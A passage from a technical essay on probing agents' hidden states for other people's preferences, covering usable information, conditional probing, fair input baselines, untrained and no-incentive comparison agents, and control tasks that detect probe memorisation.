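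Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied this to BERT, a language model. They argued that BERT almost certainly gives every sentence a unique set of activations, so one could in principle recover the sentence from them. If so, the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. They concluded that a perfect probe would reveal something about language but nothing about BERT's representations.

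An agent's network is more likely to lose information from its inputs than to add any. An agent that doesn't need information about the human might compute the same hidden state from two screens that differ only in the human's mood. A perfect probe could detect that loss but could never detect a gain in information.

Pimentel and colleagues trained probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, using either BERT's activations or fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. In theory, BERT's activations should be at least as informative, because they depend on both the word and its context. But in six languages the BERT probes did slightly worse. In Turkish, they left 0.36 bits of uncertainty per word, compared with 0.23 for fastText. The researchers attributed this to limited training data and called for a rigorous definition of how easy information is to extract.

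Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, called the earlier conclusion unintuitive and traced it to mutual information's assumption that the true probabilities are already known. If you already know how many apples it takes to anger the human, you can tell from the screen whether the human is angry. But the agent had to learn that rule during training, and mutual information doesn't account for that learning, which is the most interesting part for agents.

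### Usable information

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accepted the theorem but argued that mutual information was the wrong thing to estimate. A unique serial number for every possible sentence would have as much mutual information with the grammar as BERT's activations do, but would be far less useful to a probe.

They proposed measuring usable information instead, also called V-information, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) had defined in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. V is a family of probes that the researcher chooses, such as all linear probes. The V-entropy is the lowest average uncertainty that any probe in the family can reach:

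H_V(label | input) = minimum over probes f in V of the average of −log₂ f(correct label | input)

Here f(correct label | input) is the probability that the probe assigns to the right answer. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, since a family may only approach its best score.) H_V(label) is the same quantity for probes that receive no input and have to give one constant guess. The usable information is the difference between them:

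I_V(input → label) = H_V(label) − H_V(label | input)

The family V must include probes that ignore their input, so that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase when a network processes its input. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages. A message has the same mutual information with its topic whether or not it is encrypted, but an ordinary language-processing program can extract almost no information about the topic from the encrypted version. Decryption therefore increases usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because processing only makes existing information more usable.

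For example, suppose one person likes a lamp on and another likes it off. Each is in the room half the time, and the lamp is on half the time at random. The agent's input is two numbers, one for who is there and one for whether the lamp is on. Together they determine whether the person is satisfied, so the mutual information between the input and the person's satisfaction is 1 bit.

A linear probe on the two numbers, however, gets 0 bits of usable information. Any weight it puts on the lamp improves its predictions for one person and worsens them at least as much for the other, so it does best by always outputting 50%. If a unit in the agent's network is active whenever the lamp matches the person's taste, a linear probe on the hidden state gets the full 1 bit, because the agent has already combined the person with the lamp.

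A probe with one hidden layer can also combine the two numbers, and it would get 1 bit from either the inputs or the hidden state. The hidden state's advantage therefore depends on the choice of V, and a researcher who reports an advantage should always say which probe family they used. The choice of V can also make a hidden state do badly. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation that stores the label in a very nonlinear form may contain a lot of information but little that a simple probe can use.

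### Baselined and conditional probing

The usual comparison trains one probe on the hidden state and another on the input, then subtracts. Hewitt and colleagues call this baselined probing:

Perf(hidden) − Perf(input)

Perf can be any measure of performance on held-out data. If it is the average log₂ probability of the correct label, the difference in Perf between the hidden state and the input estimates how many more bits of usable information the hidden state has. Wichers's comparison was also baselined, with an AUC of 0.93 for the hidden state and 0.80 for the image.

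Subtraction can be misleading when the hidden state and the input are informative in different situations. Hewitt and colleagues therefore propose conditional probing, which gives the input to both probes:

Perf(input and hidden) − Perf(input and zeros)

The zeros take the place of the hidden state in the second probe, so that both probes have the same size. This difference estimates the conditional V-information, which is how much the hidden state adds for a probe that already has the input:

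I_V(hidden → label | input) = H_V(label | input) − H_V(label | input, hidden)

Suppose there are two kinds of state, and a person is satisfied in half the states of each kind. Every probe can see a flag that marks a state's kind. In the first kind, which makes up 80% of states, a probe can read the satisfaction label perfectly from the input but not at all from the hidden state. In the other 20%, the reverse is true.

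| What the probe gets | Bits in the first kind (80%) | Bits in the second kind (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Hidden state | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

Baselined probing gives 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 bits, which makes the hidden state look much worse than the input. Conditional probing gives 1.0 − 0.8 = +0.2 bits, which is all the uncertainty left after probing the input.

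This could easily happen with preferences. In the version of the apple game with two humans, the apple count determines the preference in most states, and the humans differ only in the rest. An agent might keep track of which human it is dealing with but store the count in a form that the probe can't read. Baselined probing would then give a negative result even though the agent had learned to tell the humans apart.

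The measured gain also depends on the probe family. Suppose each source gives a random answer, instead of no answer, in the states where it is uninformative. A probe then has to use the flag to select the right source, which a linear probe can't do. At best, it can assign full probability to the sources' shared answer when they agree and favor the input's answer when they don't. Conditional probing with linear probes would then give only about 0.11 bits, although a more flexible family would still give the full 0.2.

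With unlimited data, the conditional result is never lower than the baselined one, because a probe with both sources can ignore the input and do as well as a probe on the hidden state alone. So a positive baselined result shows that the hidden state adds something for that family, but a negative one does not settle whether it does. For a family that contains every possible function, the conditional result is zero, because the probe could compute the hidden state from the input.

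In language models, the choice between baselined and conditional probing changes the results for some properties but not others. Hewitt and colleagues measured how much two layers of the language model ELMo revealed about parts of speech beyond what fixed word vectors provide. Baselined probing gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, which suggests that the second layer had lost a fifth of this information. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss was information that the word vectors already provided. In a larger model, RoBERTa, conditioning also changed the results for parts of speech, but not for names or sentiment.

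### Estimating the bits

Measuring performance in bits penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a few of them can distort a comparison. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.1%, that one example adds about 10 bits to the total loss. One such mistake in 100 test examples raises the average loss by 0.1 bits, half of the effect in the example above. It is therefore worth checking that a probe's probabilities are realistic before comparing bits, and reporting accuracy or AUC as well.

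Class weighting causes a similar problem. When one label is rare, researchers often make mistakes on it count for more during training. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* works out what this does to a probe's output. If mistakes on the positive label count ρ times as much, and the true probability of that label is η, the ideal probe outputs

p = ρη / (1 − η + ρη)

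If people are angry in 10% of states and the researcher weights those states by 9 to compensate, a state with a 10% chance of anger gets an output of 50%. The weighting keeps the states in the same order, so it doesn't affect AUC, but the measurement in bits will be wrong unless the researcher first converts the outputs back to η.

Small samples are the other difficulty. Conditional probing is guaranteed not to give a negative result only with the best probe in the family, and 50 labels are rarely enough to find that probe. A probe given both the image and the hidden state can overfit in more ways than a probe given only one of them, so it can easily do worse than either single-input probe on held-out data. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error in estimates of usable information. For typical families, this bound shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving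 it takes four times as many. Repeating the comparison over several random splits at least shows how large the error is.

### Three agents and three landmarks

Matiisen and colleagues used linear probes to predict which landmark each of the other agents would end up at. The probes were right 50% to 70% of the time when given an agent's first hidden layer, and less often when given its observations. This is baselined probing with linear probes as the probe family, and it is a useful case because the inputs are so simple.

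Each observation consisted of 14 numbers: the agent's own velocity and position, and the positions of the landmarks and the other agents relative to it. Matiisen and colleagues recorded 4,000 episodes, held out a quarter of them for testing, and trained a separate readout for each of the 25 time steps. The readouts were more accurate than chance at the first step, and their accuracy rose during the episode. Accuracy was lower for the second hidden layer than for the first, and the agent's chosen actions gave no information about where the other agents were going. These results fit a network that computes where the other agents are heading, uses that to choose an action, and discards it in the process.

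This result has a plainer explanation than the paper's, which is that the agents model intentions. A good guess is that each agent will go to the landmark nearest to it. Comparing distances involves multiplying coordinates, which a linear readout of the 14 numbers can't do. The first hidden layer may have computed something close to those distances, which would be enough to improve the readout. A small neural network on the 14 numbers could probably do the same. If it had also reached 50% to 70%, the result would show only that the agents make the others' destinations linearly readable. The hidden layer also gives a linear readout 128 features instead of 14, so even an untrained layer might have helped.

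The problem of constant guesses is easier to see when the destination's entropy is measured in bits. With the original training method, one agent chose the same landmark in 99% of successful episodes, so its destination had an entropy of about 0.08 bits, compared with 1.58 bits for three equally likely landmarks. Probes on the observations and on the hidden layer would both have had almost perfect accuracy, and the difference between them would have been close to zero, whatever the agents had learned. Scoring the probes against the majority share, as Allchin does, wouldn't have helped much, because they could have beaten it by only one percentage point.

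Shuffling the agents' order solved this because the order determines where each agent's data appears in the others' observations. An agent could no longer assume that the partner in a certain position always went to a certain landmark. The shuffling was also part of training, so it changed the agents as well as the test. The 50% to 70% figure comes from agents that had to pay attention to their partners, and the original agents may have learned much less about theirs.

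### Building a fair input baseline

A weak baseline makes any hidden state look informative. The baseline's strength depends mostly on its inputs, its capacity and how thoroughly it is tuned.

The baseline should receive the same history as the agent. If the agent receives several frames at once, the baseline should too, and if the agent is recurrent, the baseline needs its own memory or a summary of the earlier steps. The baseline also shouldn't receive more information than the agent did. If it read the human's limit from the simulator's code, it would easily outperform the probe, and the comparison wouldn't show what the hidden state adds to the agent's inputs.

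*Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* uses hidden states to predict when a language-model agent needs to compress its record of past steps. A probe on the hidden state had an AUC of 0.829, compared with 0.616 for a baseline using word frequencies in the text. But as the paper acknowledges, the baseline used only the task description and the two most recent steps, while the model processed the full history. When the model processed only the shorter text, the probe's AUC fell to 0.776, so the longer history accounted for about a quarter of the gap.

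The same experiment shows why it is useful to try several baselines. A baseline that used only the length of the history and the number of turns so far had an AUC of 0.751, much better than the word frequencies. Adding the type of tool that the agent last used raised this to 0.758. The hidden state's lead over the strongest baseline was therefore about 0.07, a third of its lead over the word frequencies. In the apple game, the equivalent baseline would receive only the number of apples, the time left and whether the fence is on.

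The capability of the probes is harder to match. A linear probe on pixels is too weak a baseline, even if the probe on the hidden state is also linear, because no single pixel has a consistent meaning. It would be less accurate than a linear probe on almost any hidden state, for almost any label.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They used linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Probes on the hidden state did far better than probes on the observation. However, the smallest probes received only the data for the square in question, which in the observation is just what is on the square now, but in the hidden state can include information that the network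 has gathered from the rest of the board.

Bush and colleagues therefore also gave both probes the eight surrounding squares. The baseline improved a lot and the hidden-state probe hardly at all, which suggests that the agent had already collected what it needed at each square. The hidden-state probe was still clearly more accurate. But even this baseline was linear and used only nine squares, so it couldn't have traced a path across the board. The result answers Bush and colleagues' main question by showing that the agent's plan is easy to read at each square, but it leaves open how well a capable network could have predicted the agent's moves from the board.

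*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) suggests that a probe meant to measure how much information a network component could extract from a hidden state should have the same architecture as that component. The paper applies this to attention heads, the parts of a language model that combine information from different words. A probe built like an attention head could extract up to 28.0 of the roughly 31.2 bits that describe an English sentence's grammatical structure, while a more restricted probe of the kind used in earlier work extracted only 23. BERT's actual attention heads showed little sign of computing this structure, so the probe's result shows only how much of the information they could use.

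In a standard deep Q-network, the last hidden layer feeds into a linear layer, so a linear probe is the natural choice for probing the hidden layer. The rest of the agent's network processes the input, so by the same reasoning the matching input baseline is a network with the agent's architecture, trained from fresh weights to predict the label. This baseline is much stronger than a linear probe on pixels, but it needs more labels because it has to learn to process the screen from scratch. For language models, a separate text encoder can serve as the input baseline instead.

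Both probes should get the same tuning effort, including the same number of settings and the same labels for choosing among them. Wichers did this for the image baseline. Otherwise, a researcher who wants the hidden state to do better will naturally spend longer tuning its probe, and the few points of AUC gained can be as large as the effect being measured.

Since no single probe family is right for every purpose, the safest approach is to run several on both sides and look at the pattern:

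| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The hidden state wins with linear probes, and the two tie with large ones | The agent has made the label easier to read, and a capable network can do the same from the inputs |
| The hidden state wins with every family | The label takes a lot of computation or knowledge to work out, or the input baseline has too few labels |
| The input wins with every family | The agent has discarded some of the information or stored it in a form that is hard to read |
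| The input wins alone, but adding the hidden state improves it | The hidden state is useful in states where the input probe fails |

Only conditional probing can reveal the last pattern. For images, the probe is a convolutional network that processes the picture and receives the hidden state at one of its later layers.

### Rooms that people have arranged

An input baseline for preferences also has to account for what can be inferred from the surroundings. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, a simulated person called Alice acts in a room before a robot arrives, so the robot sees only the result. If an unbroken vase stands in the middle of Alice's most direct route, their algorithm infers that she walked around it and so cares about vases. If a basket that was empty when she started now holds two apples, the algorithm infers that she wants apples collected. A probe for "Alice cares about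 vases" could therefore succeed on an agent that has never seen Alice do anything.

A weak baseline can't make inferences like these. Shah and colleagues gave their algorithm the rules of the environment, a list of relevant features and an assumption about how long Alice had been acting. The assumed duration matters because two apples after a few steps suggest that she wants apples, but two after a hundred steps suggest that she doesn't care much, since she could have picked many more. A convolutional network trained on 50 labels has none of this information. If it fails where a probe of the hidden state succeeds, the agent may have learned a lot about the person, or it may just have learned how rooms come to look the way they do.

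One way to separate the two is to use the first frame of the episode as the baseline in conditional probing:

Perf(first frame and hidden) − Perf(first frame and zeros)

Comparing the probe with a first-frame baseline measures what the hidden state adds to the initial view of the room, before the agent has seen the person do anything. If a capable probe gains nothing from hidden states late in the episode, there is no sign that the agent learned about this person by watching them. If the gain grows during the episode, the agent has picked up something from events after the first frame. A baseline with the full history is still needed to tell whether the agent did more than remember those events.

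A room's layout doesn't reveal some preferences. When the vase was far from any route that Alice would sensibly take, and the algorithm was given her starting position, it inferred nothing about vases and the robot broke the vase. Cases like this make good test states because a probe can't get the preference from the layout. A researcher can create more of them by assigning rooms to people at random, so that a careful person is as likely as a careless one to live among unbroken vases. The agent should also train in such rooms. Otherwise its hidden states during testing may be unlike any it produced before, and the probe could score low just because the rooms were unfamiliar.

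## Comparing with agents that had no reason to learn the preference

A probe can do better on an agent's hidden state than on its inputs even if the agent has learned nothing about the person. Neural networks mix their inputs, and some mixtures happen to make the label easier to read. To check for this, a researcher can run the same probe on an untrained network with the same architecture and on a network that trained in the same world without any reason to learn the preference.

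### What random weights can do

In the lamp example, the label depends on only two bits, but no linear probe on those bits can compute it. Let a be 0 when the person who likes the lamp on is in the room and 1 when the person who likes it off is, and let b be 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. Whoever is in the room is satisfied when a and b differ, so the label is the exclusive-or of a and b.

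The bits then go into three units with arbitrary weights. Each unit outputs its weighted sum, or 0 if the sum is negative, as is standard in neural networks.

| a | b | Satisfied | Unit 1: max(0, 2a − b) | Unit 2: max(0, 3b − a) | Unit 3: max(0, a + b) | 1.2 × unit 1 + 0.8 × unit 2 − 1.4 × unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
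| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The last column shows the output of a linear probe on the three units. It matches the label in every row, although the units' weights do not depend on the label. The probe works because units 1 and 2 each have one positive and one negative weight, so their response to one bit depends on the other. A unit with two positive weights only adds the bits, and a unit with two negative weights always outputs 0. Three random units are often too few, but a layer with dozens is almost always enough.

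Brains may do this too. In a chapter of *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* (2023), Jiang and Song describe neurons that respond to nonlinear mixtures of features. This mixing makes more distinctions linearly readable, and they report a suggestion that random wiring produces it.

The trick works less well on large inputs. Two bits have only four combinations, so a probe can see all of them during training. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (2023) points out that randomly connected networks generalise poorly to new inputs because they can make similar patterns less similar. In one experiment, *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) trained small networks on 32-bit strings. Half of each string carried a simple feature, and the other half carried a feature computed with an exclusive-or. A linear probe could read the simple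 feature even when it was useless for the network's task, but could reliably read the exclusive-or feature only when the network was using it.

Researchers often penalise large probe weights to prevent overfitting, but this penalty can also affect the comparison. In a toy network analysed in *Compressed Computation* (2025), reading the exclusive-or of two inputs takes weights about 2.4 times as large overall as reading one of the inputs. A strong penalty could therefore hide an exclusive-or that a probe could otherwise read from an untrained network, so it's safer to tune the penalty separately for each network.

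### The untrained baseline

To build this baseline, a researcher runs an untrained network with the agent's architecture and random initial weights on the same inputs, then trains the same kind of probe on its activations. The result depends on the random weights, so the procedure is worth repeating with several sets of them.

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one can show that a probe's high accuracy owes little to training. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) studied a network that builds molecules step by step and was trained on a reward for drug-likeness. Linear probes on its activations explained 99.6% of the variation in molecule size and detected halogens with an AUC of 1.000. But probes on an untrained copy of the architecture came within 0.036 of the trained network's score on all eleven properties. For drug-likeness, probes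 explained 58.6% of the variation with training and 58.1% without.

Training rewarded drug-likeness directly, yet even the probe for drug-likeness showed almost no effect of training. The trained network could build high-reward molecules and the untrained one couldn't, so training had clearly changed something that these probes didn't detect. A S and colleagues used only one set of random weights, but they ran both networks on the same 32,054 molecules, so a difference in data can't explain the result. All eleven properties follow directly from the structure of the molecule, which the network receives as input. A preference that is plain from the current screen likewise follows directly from the agent's input.

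Training can also make a feature harder for a probe to read. Hermann and Lampinen used pictures of a large letter made of copies of a small letter. On an untrained image network, linear probes identified each letter more than 60% of the time, while guessing would be right 4.3% of the time. Training the network to name one letter made that letter easier to read and the other harder, though probes could still read both. An agent's probe score can therefore be far above guessing but lower than it was before training.

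A score below the untrained baseline doesn't show that the feature was useless to the agent either. When shape and colour both predicted the right answer perfectly, image networks learned mainly colour, and in some layers shape was harder to decode than in an untrained network. In the apple game, an agent that could predict its losses equally well from the apple count or the human's expression might learn only the count, and a probe for the expression could then score lower than it would on an untrained agent.

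Untrained networks are also a useful check on memory. *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) trained recurrent networks to predict how a simulated world would change, with an extra training term that rewarded them for making some of the world's features linearly readable. Features outside the training objective became easier to read than in an untrained network only when this term had a very large weight.

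### Removing or replacing the incentive

An untrained network can't play the game, so if a probe does better on a trained agent, that only shows that training helped. Training may have taught the agent general skills, such as locating objects on a screen, that would help a probe for almost anything. An agent trained in the same world, but with no incentive to learn the preference, has those skills too, which is why the AUC of 0.79 for the no-incentive agent was such useful evidence in the gridworld.

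There are several ways to remove the agent's incentive to learn the preference, but each also changes something else. If the preference stops affecting the reward, the agent has less to learn overall and will behave differently. If every person in training has the same preference, the agent also gets no experience with people who differ. If the agent can't act on the preference, it may see less of how people react.

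Replacing the incentive avoids some of these problems. In one version of the apple game, an angry human could take apples, while a flag that sometimes turns red has no effect. In another, wind could blow apples away whenever the flag is red, while the human's anger is harmless. Both agents would need to predict a loss and decide when to protect their apples. A researcher would probe both agents for the human's anger and the flag's colour. If the anger probe is more accurate on the first agent and the flag probe is more accurate on the second, neither general skill nor the difficulty of one label can explain the pattern. Hermann and Lampinen used this design when they trained networks to recognise shape, texture or colour and probed each network for all three.

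### Cooks with different speeds

The closest published experiment on agents that model other agents is by Mon-Williams and colleagues. It uses Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and score by delivering soup. One cook is the agent, a recurrent network. Its partner can prepare ingredients or serve soup, and has to wait a certain number of steps between actions at each task. These waiting times vary between partners, and the agent can't see them. The agent can choose its partner's task at every step, so it delivers more soup if it works out which task the partner is faster at.

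Mon-Williams and colleagues compared this agent with three others:

- a single-partner agent, which trained with one partner only
- a non-influential agent, which trained with varied partners but couldn't assign tasks
- a memoryless agent, which chose its actions from the current observation alone

The main agent delivered more soup than the single-partner and memoryless agents, and was better at giving partners the task they did faster. When a partner's speeds reversed halfway through an episode, an agent that had trained with such changes recovered, and its hidden states moved towards those it normally had with the new kind of partner.

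Each of the three recurrent agents played 20 episodes with each of 46 partners in each of 5 kitchen layouts, for a total of 4,600 episodes per agent type. Linear probes then predicted the partner's speed at one of the tasks from the agent's hidden state, averaged from the start of the episode up to a given step. For all three agents, accuracy started at the level of probes on random numbers and rose during the episode. It was highest for the main agent and lowest for the non-influential one, below even the agent that had trained with a single partner. The paper plots these accuracies without stating their values, so it is better evidence for the ranking than for the size of the differences.

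The ranking supports the idea that agents learn more about a partner when they can use the information. However, the single-partner agent had no reason to distinguish fast partners from slow ones, since it had met only one, and its hidden states still revealed their speeds to some extent. A recurrent network probably retains traces of recent events whatever it was trained for, and a fast partner leaves different traces from a slow one. An untrained recurrent network would have shown how much of the accuracy came from these traces, while the random numbers used as a baseline only show what guessing would achieve.

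It is also odd that the non-influential agent came last, because it had trained with varied partners. Training may have suppressed the information, as it did for irrelevant features in Hermann and Lampinen's image networks. That agent saw differences in speed that it could do little about and may have learned to ignore them, whereas the single-partner agent never saw such differences.

The paper's appendix mentions an agent that could have provided a cleaner comparison. When the researchers made the main agent faster, it needed its partner less and settled on a strategy that didn't depend on the partner's speeds. This agent could still assign tasks and would still meet varied partners, so comparing it with the original would have varied the incentive to learn the preference while keeping most other things the same.

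Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained agents that could see only their own square. These agents delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for a single-partner agent and 1.08 for a memoryless one. The researchers describe this as partner modelling too, but they base that on the agents' performance with new partners, not on a probe.

These labels all describe abilities, not preferences. The cooks share one reward, so the partner has no preferences that the agent doesn't share. A version about preferences could use partners who are equally fast at both tasks but dislike one and stop working if they have to do it for too long. The main agent would then have a reason to learn which task its partner dislikes, and the same comparisons would apply.

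Without comparison agents, rising probe accuracy during an episode isn't enough to show that an agent represents another's preference. The blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* describes two agents that had to reach separate goals through three corridors. A linear probe on one agent's hidden state predicted which corridor the other was heading for. The probe's F1 score (which penalises both misses and false alarms; 1 is perfect) rose from 0.344 at the start, about chance, to 0.903 by step five. But by then, the other agent's position on the small grid may have revealed its destination. The two agents also shared network weights, and according to the post, the apparent knowledge of the partner's intent could be a by-product of this.

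### Relevant and irrelevant variables in one agent

A single agent can also have reason to learn some things and not others, if only some of what it observes matters to its task. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) tested this in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*. In one of their tasks, a signal at the start of a long corridor indicates whether the agent should turn up or down at the other end to find treasure. In another, the agent climbs a mountain guided only by noisy readings of its altitude.

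For each history of observations and actions, they computed or approximated the belief, which is the probability of every possible state of the environment given that history. An agent that knows the belief needs nothing else from its history to act optimally. At intervals during training, they estimated the mutual information between the belief and the hidden state. They used a neural network to estimate a lower bound on the mutual information, so their method could detect information stored in forms too complicated for a linear probe.

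The mutual information rose as the agents learned. With a corridor of length 50, an optimal agent passes through 102 equally likely states, so the belief has log₂(102) ≈ 6.67 bits of entropy. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits, and none with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. The increase means that the networks learned to keep more of the information in their history.

Lambrechts and colleagues then added one or four variables that drifted randomly and had no effect on the task, and gave the agent noisy readings of them. During training, the mutual information rose with the belief about the original task and fell with the belief about the drifting variables. This happened in both environments and with most of the five types of recurrent network they tried. In the corridor task, one type didn't lose the irrelevant information, and with four irrelevant variables it also failed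 to learn the task.

With four drifting variables, the hidden state still held more bits about the variables than about the task at the end of training, because there was more to know about them. An agent could likewise still hold a lot of information about a person while gradually discarding it, so whether the amount is rising or falling is more informative than how large it is.

Part of the fall may have come from shorter episodes. A good agent reaches the treasure sooner, so the drifting variables have less time to wander and there is less to know about them. But the fall continued long after the agents had found the optimal strategy, when their episodes should no longer have been getting shorter, so the networks probably were discarding the information.

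### Probing every agent on the same inputs

As in the gridworld, agents with different training visit different states. This can create a gap in probe accuracy between two agents even if their hidden states encode the preference equally well, or hide a real difference between them.

Suppose that, for each of two agents, a probe for the human's anger is right 95% of the time when the apple count is well below or well above the limit, and 60% of the time when the count is close to it. The first agent loses apples when the human is angry, so it collects as many as it safely can and spends half its time close to the limit. The second loses nothing when the human is angry, so it goes straight past the limit and spends only a tenth of its time close to it.

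first agent: 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%

second agent: 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%

The agent with no incentive looks 14 points better, although the probe is equally accurate for both agents in any given state.

The remedy is to replay the same recorded episodes through every network, including the untrained one, so that every probe gets the same examples, labels and train/test split. A recurrent network has to process each episode from the beginning, along with the recorded actions if it normally receives them, for its memory to build up as usual.

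Allchin checked how much this matters by probing each agent both on its own episodes and on episodes of random play. The agents failed to track the state of 106 automata on their own episodes and 112 on random play. Ten automata had passed only because of which states the agents tended to visit, while four that had failed passed on random play. On a task about remainders after division by 5, the probe closed 0.48 of the gap to perfect accuracy on the agents' own episodes and 0.26 on random play. The agents had visited at least 93% of the states on average, so the problem was mostly how often they visited each state.

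The Overcooked probes used each agent's own episodes, so the non-influential agent may have scored low because its episodes revealed less about its partner's speeds. The main agent could move its partner between tasks and watch it do both. The non-influential agent's partner changed task only once, halfway through, so before that the agent had seen little or nothing of the partner's speed at the other task. Replaying the main agent's episodes through the non-influential agent's network would show whether the network had learned to ignore partners' speeds or had just received less information about them.

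Shared recordings may contain situations that one of the agents never met in training. An agent that ignores the fence might produce unusual hidden states when it sees one switched on, and a probe could fail for that reason alone. It helps to record episodes from both agents and report the scores on each set separately. If the agent with the incentive does better on both sets, unfamiliar situations can't easily explain its lead. If each agent does better on its own recordings, familiarity probably explains much of the difference.

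Lambrechts and colleagues repeated their measurements with increasing numbers of random actions, up to completely random behaviour. Mutual information between the hidden state and the belief was lower with more randomness, but it still rose during training in every case, so their main result held. They ran this check with only one type of recurrent network.

### Probing during training

Many researchers save copies of an agent, called checkpoints, as it trains. The first checkpoint is an untrained network with the agent's own starting weights, so probing every checkpoint shows what training added and when. If the probe's score starts high and stays high, the architecture probably explains it. If the score rises with the reward, the agent may be learning the preference because it is useful, but improving general skills could also explain the rise. Training a no-incentive agent from the same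 starting weights and plotting both curves would help to separate these two explanations.

Comparing checkpoints of one agent also has the confound from different states, because the agent's behaviour changes as it learns. Bush and colleagues probed checkpoints of their Sokoban agent using a separate dataset for each, so differences in probe scores can reflect the positions the agent reached as well as changes in its network. Replaying one fixed set of episodes through all the checkpoints avoids this.

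Probes aren't always most accurate on the last checkpoint. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, linear probes for subgoals became less accurate when the underlying model had trained for more than 100,000 steps. A researcher who probed only the final model would have underestimated what it had represented earlier.

Training may also have stopped too soon. Allchin found almost no sign of the hidden state in agents trained with a weak method to make a binary number divisible by 3. The probe was only 2 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common state. After five times as much training, the gap was 34 points, and the agents' success rate had risen from 51% to 95% of the best achievable. On the task of ending with an even number of 1s, the probe stayed near chance after the same extra training and the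 agents did no better than random play, even though they had an incentive to keep count.

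## Checking whether the probe learned the answer by itself

Comparing the agent with untrained and no-incentive agents helps show how much of a probe's score comes from what the agent learned. But a large probe can learn the task by itself from its labelled examples. Memorising can raise its score even on new data, if what it memorised appears there too.

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe that learns to tag the activations for "walk" as a verb. Because words recur in language, the probe will be right whenever a new sentence uses "walk" as a verb, just by recognising the word, even if the language model doesn't represent grammar.

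### Labels that a probe can only memorise

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can do this by training them on a task with nothing else to learn. They gave every distinct word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "walk" might be an adverb in every sentence. They drew the tags at roughly their real frequencies, so that guessing would work about as well on the control task as on the real one. Since these tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can beat guessing only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity:

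selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They trained several probes on the first layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the 1,000-unit probe are almost equally accurate on the real tags. The larger probe is also 92.8% accurate on the random tags, so it could have got most of its real score by memorising words. That doesn't prove that it did, because a probe trained on the real tags may have learned to use something better. But the larger probe often mistakenly tagged names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company's name, as plural, and the linear probe did this much less. Hewitt and Liang suggest that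 the larger probe was combining signs of a plural with signs of a name, which would mean that it was doing some of the tagging itself.

They also trained probes to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. In the control version, each distinct word always pointed to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity was slightly negative.

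### Limiting the probe

Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the tagging probe's accuracy by only 0.1 points and more than tripled its selectivity. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, also helped, but finding the right amount took some searching. Training on fewer sentences helped with tagging but greatly reduced accuracy on the dependency task. It probably helped with tagging because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a separate tag for every word. Description length, which measures how many bits a probe needs, uses the same idea.

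Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to limit probes at the time, but it didn't reliably make them more selective. It raised the linear tagging probe's selectivity from 26.0 to 29.8 but slightly lowered the selectivity of the larger tagging probes. Early stopping, which ends training sooner, made little difference to the tagging probes but helped some of the dependency probes.

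Wichers used early stopping with every method in the gridworld to prevent overfitting. That was sensible, but it doesn't rule out memorising. Using only 50 labels was probably a better safeguard, since it left the probe little to memorise. A control task would have tested whether the probe was memorising, but the paper doesn't report one.

### What repeats in an agent's world

An agent rarely sees the same state twice. In the gridworld, the colours, positions, apple count and time left vary. If every state had its own random label, no probe could beat guessing on the test states, so selectivity would look high for any accurate probe, however large. The control labels need to depend on something that repeats but is unrelated to the preference. The colours and button positions are good candidates because Wichers randomised them. The apple count is unsuitable because the human's anger depends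 on it.

The number of different values matters too. The best possible score on a control task is the share of test cases whose value appeared in training, plus whatever guessing achieves on the rest. Suppose the human is satisfied in 70% of states and the probe trains on 50 states from different episodes. If there are 10 equally common combinations of colour and button position, the training set will contain nearly all of them:

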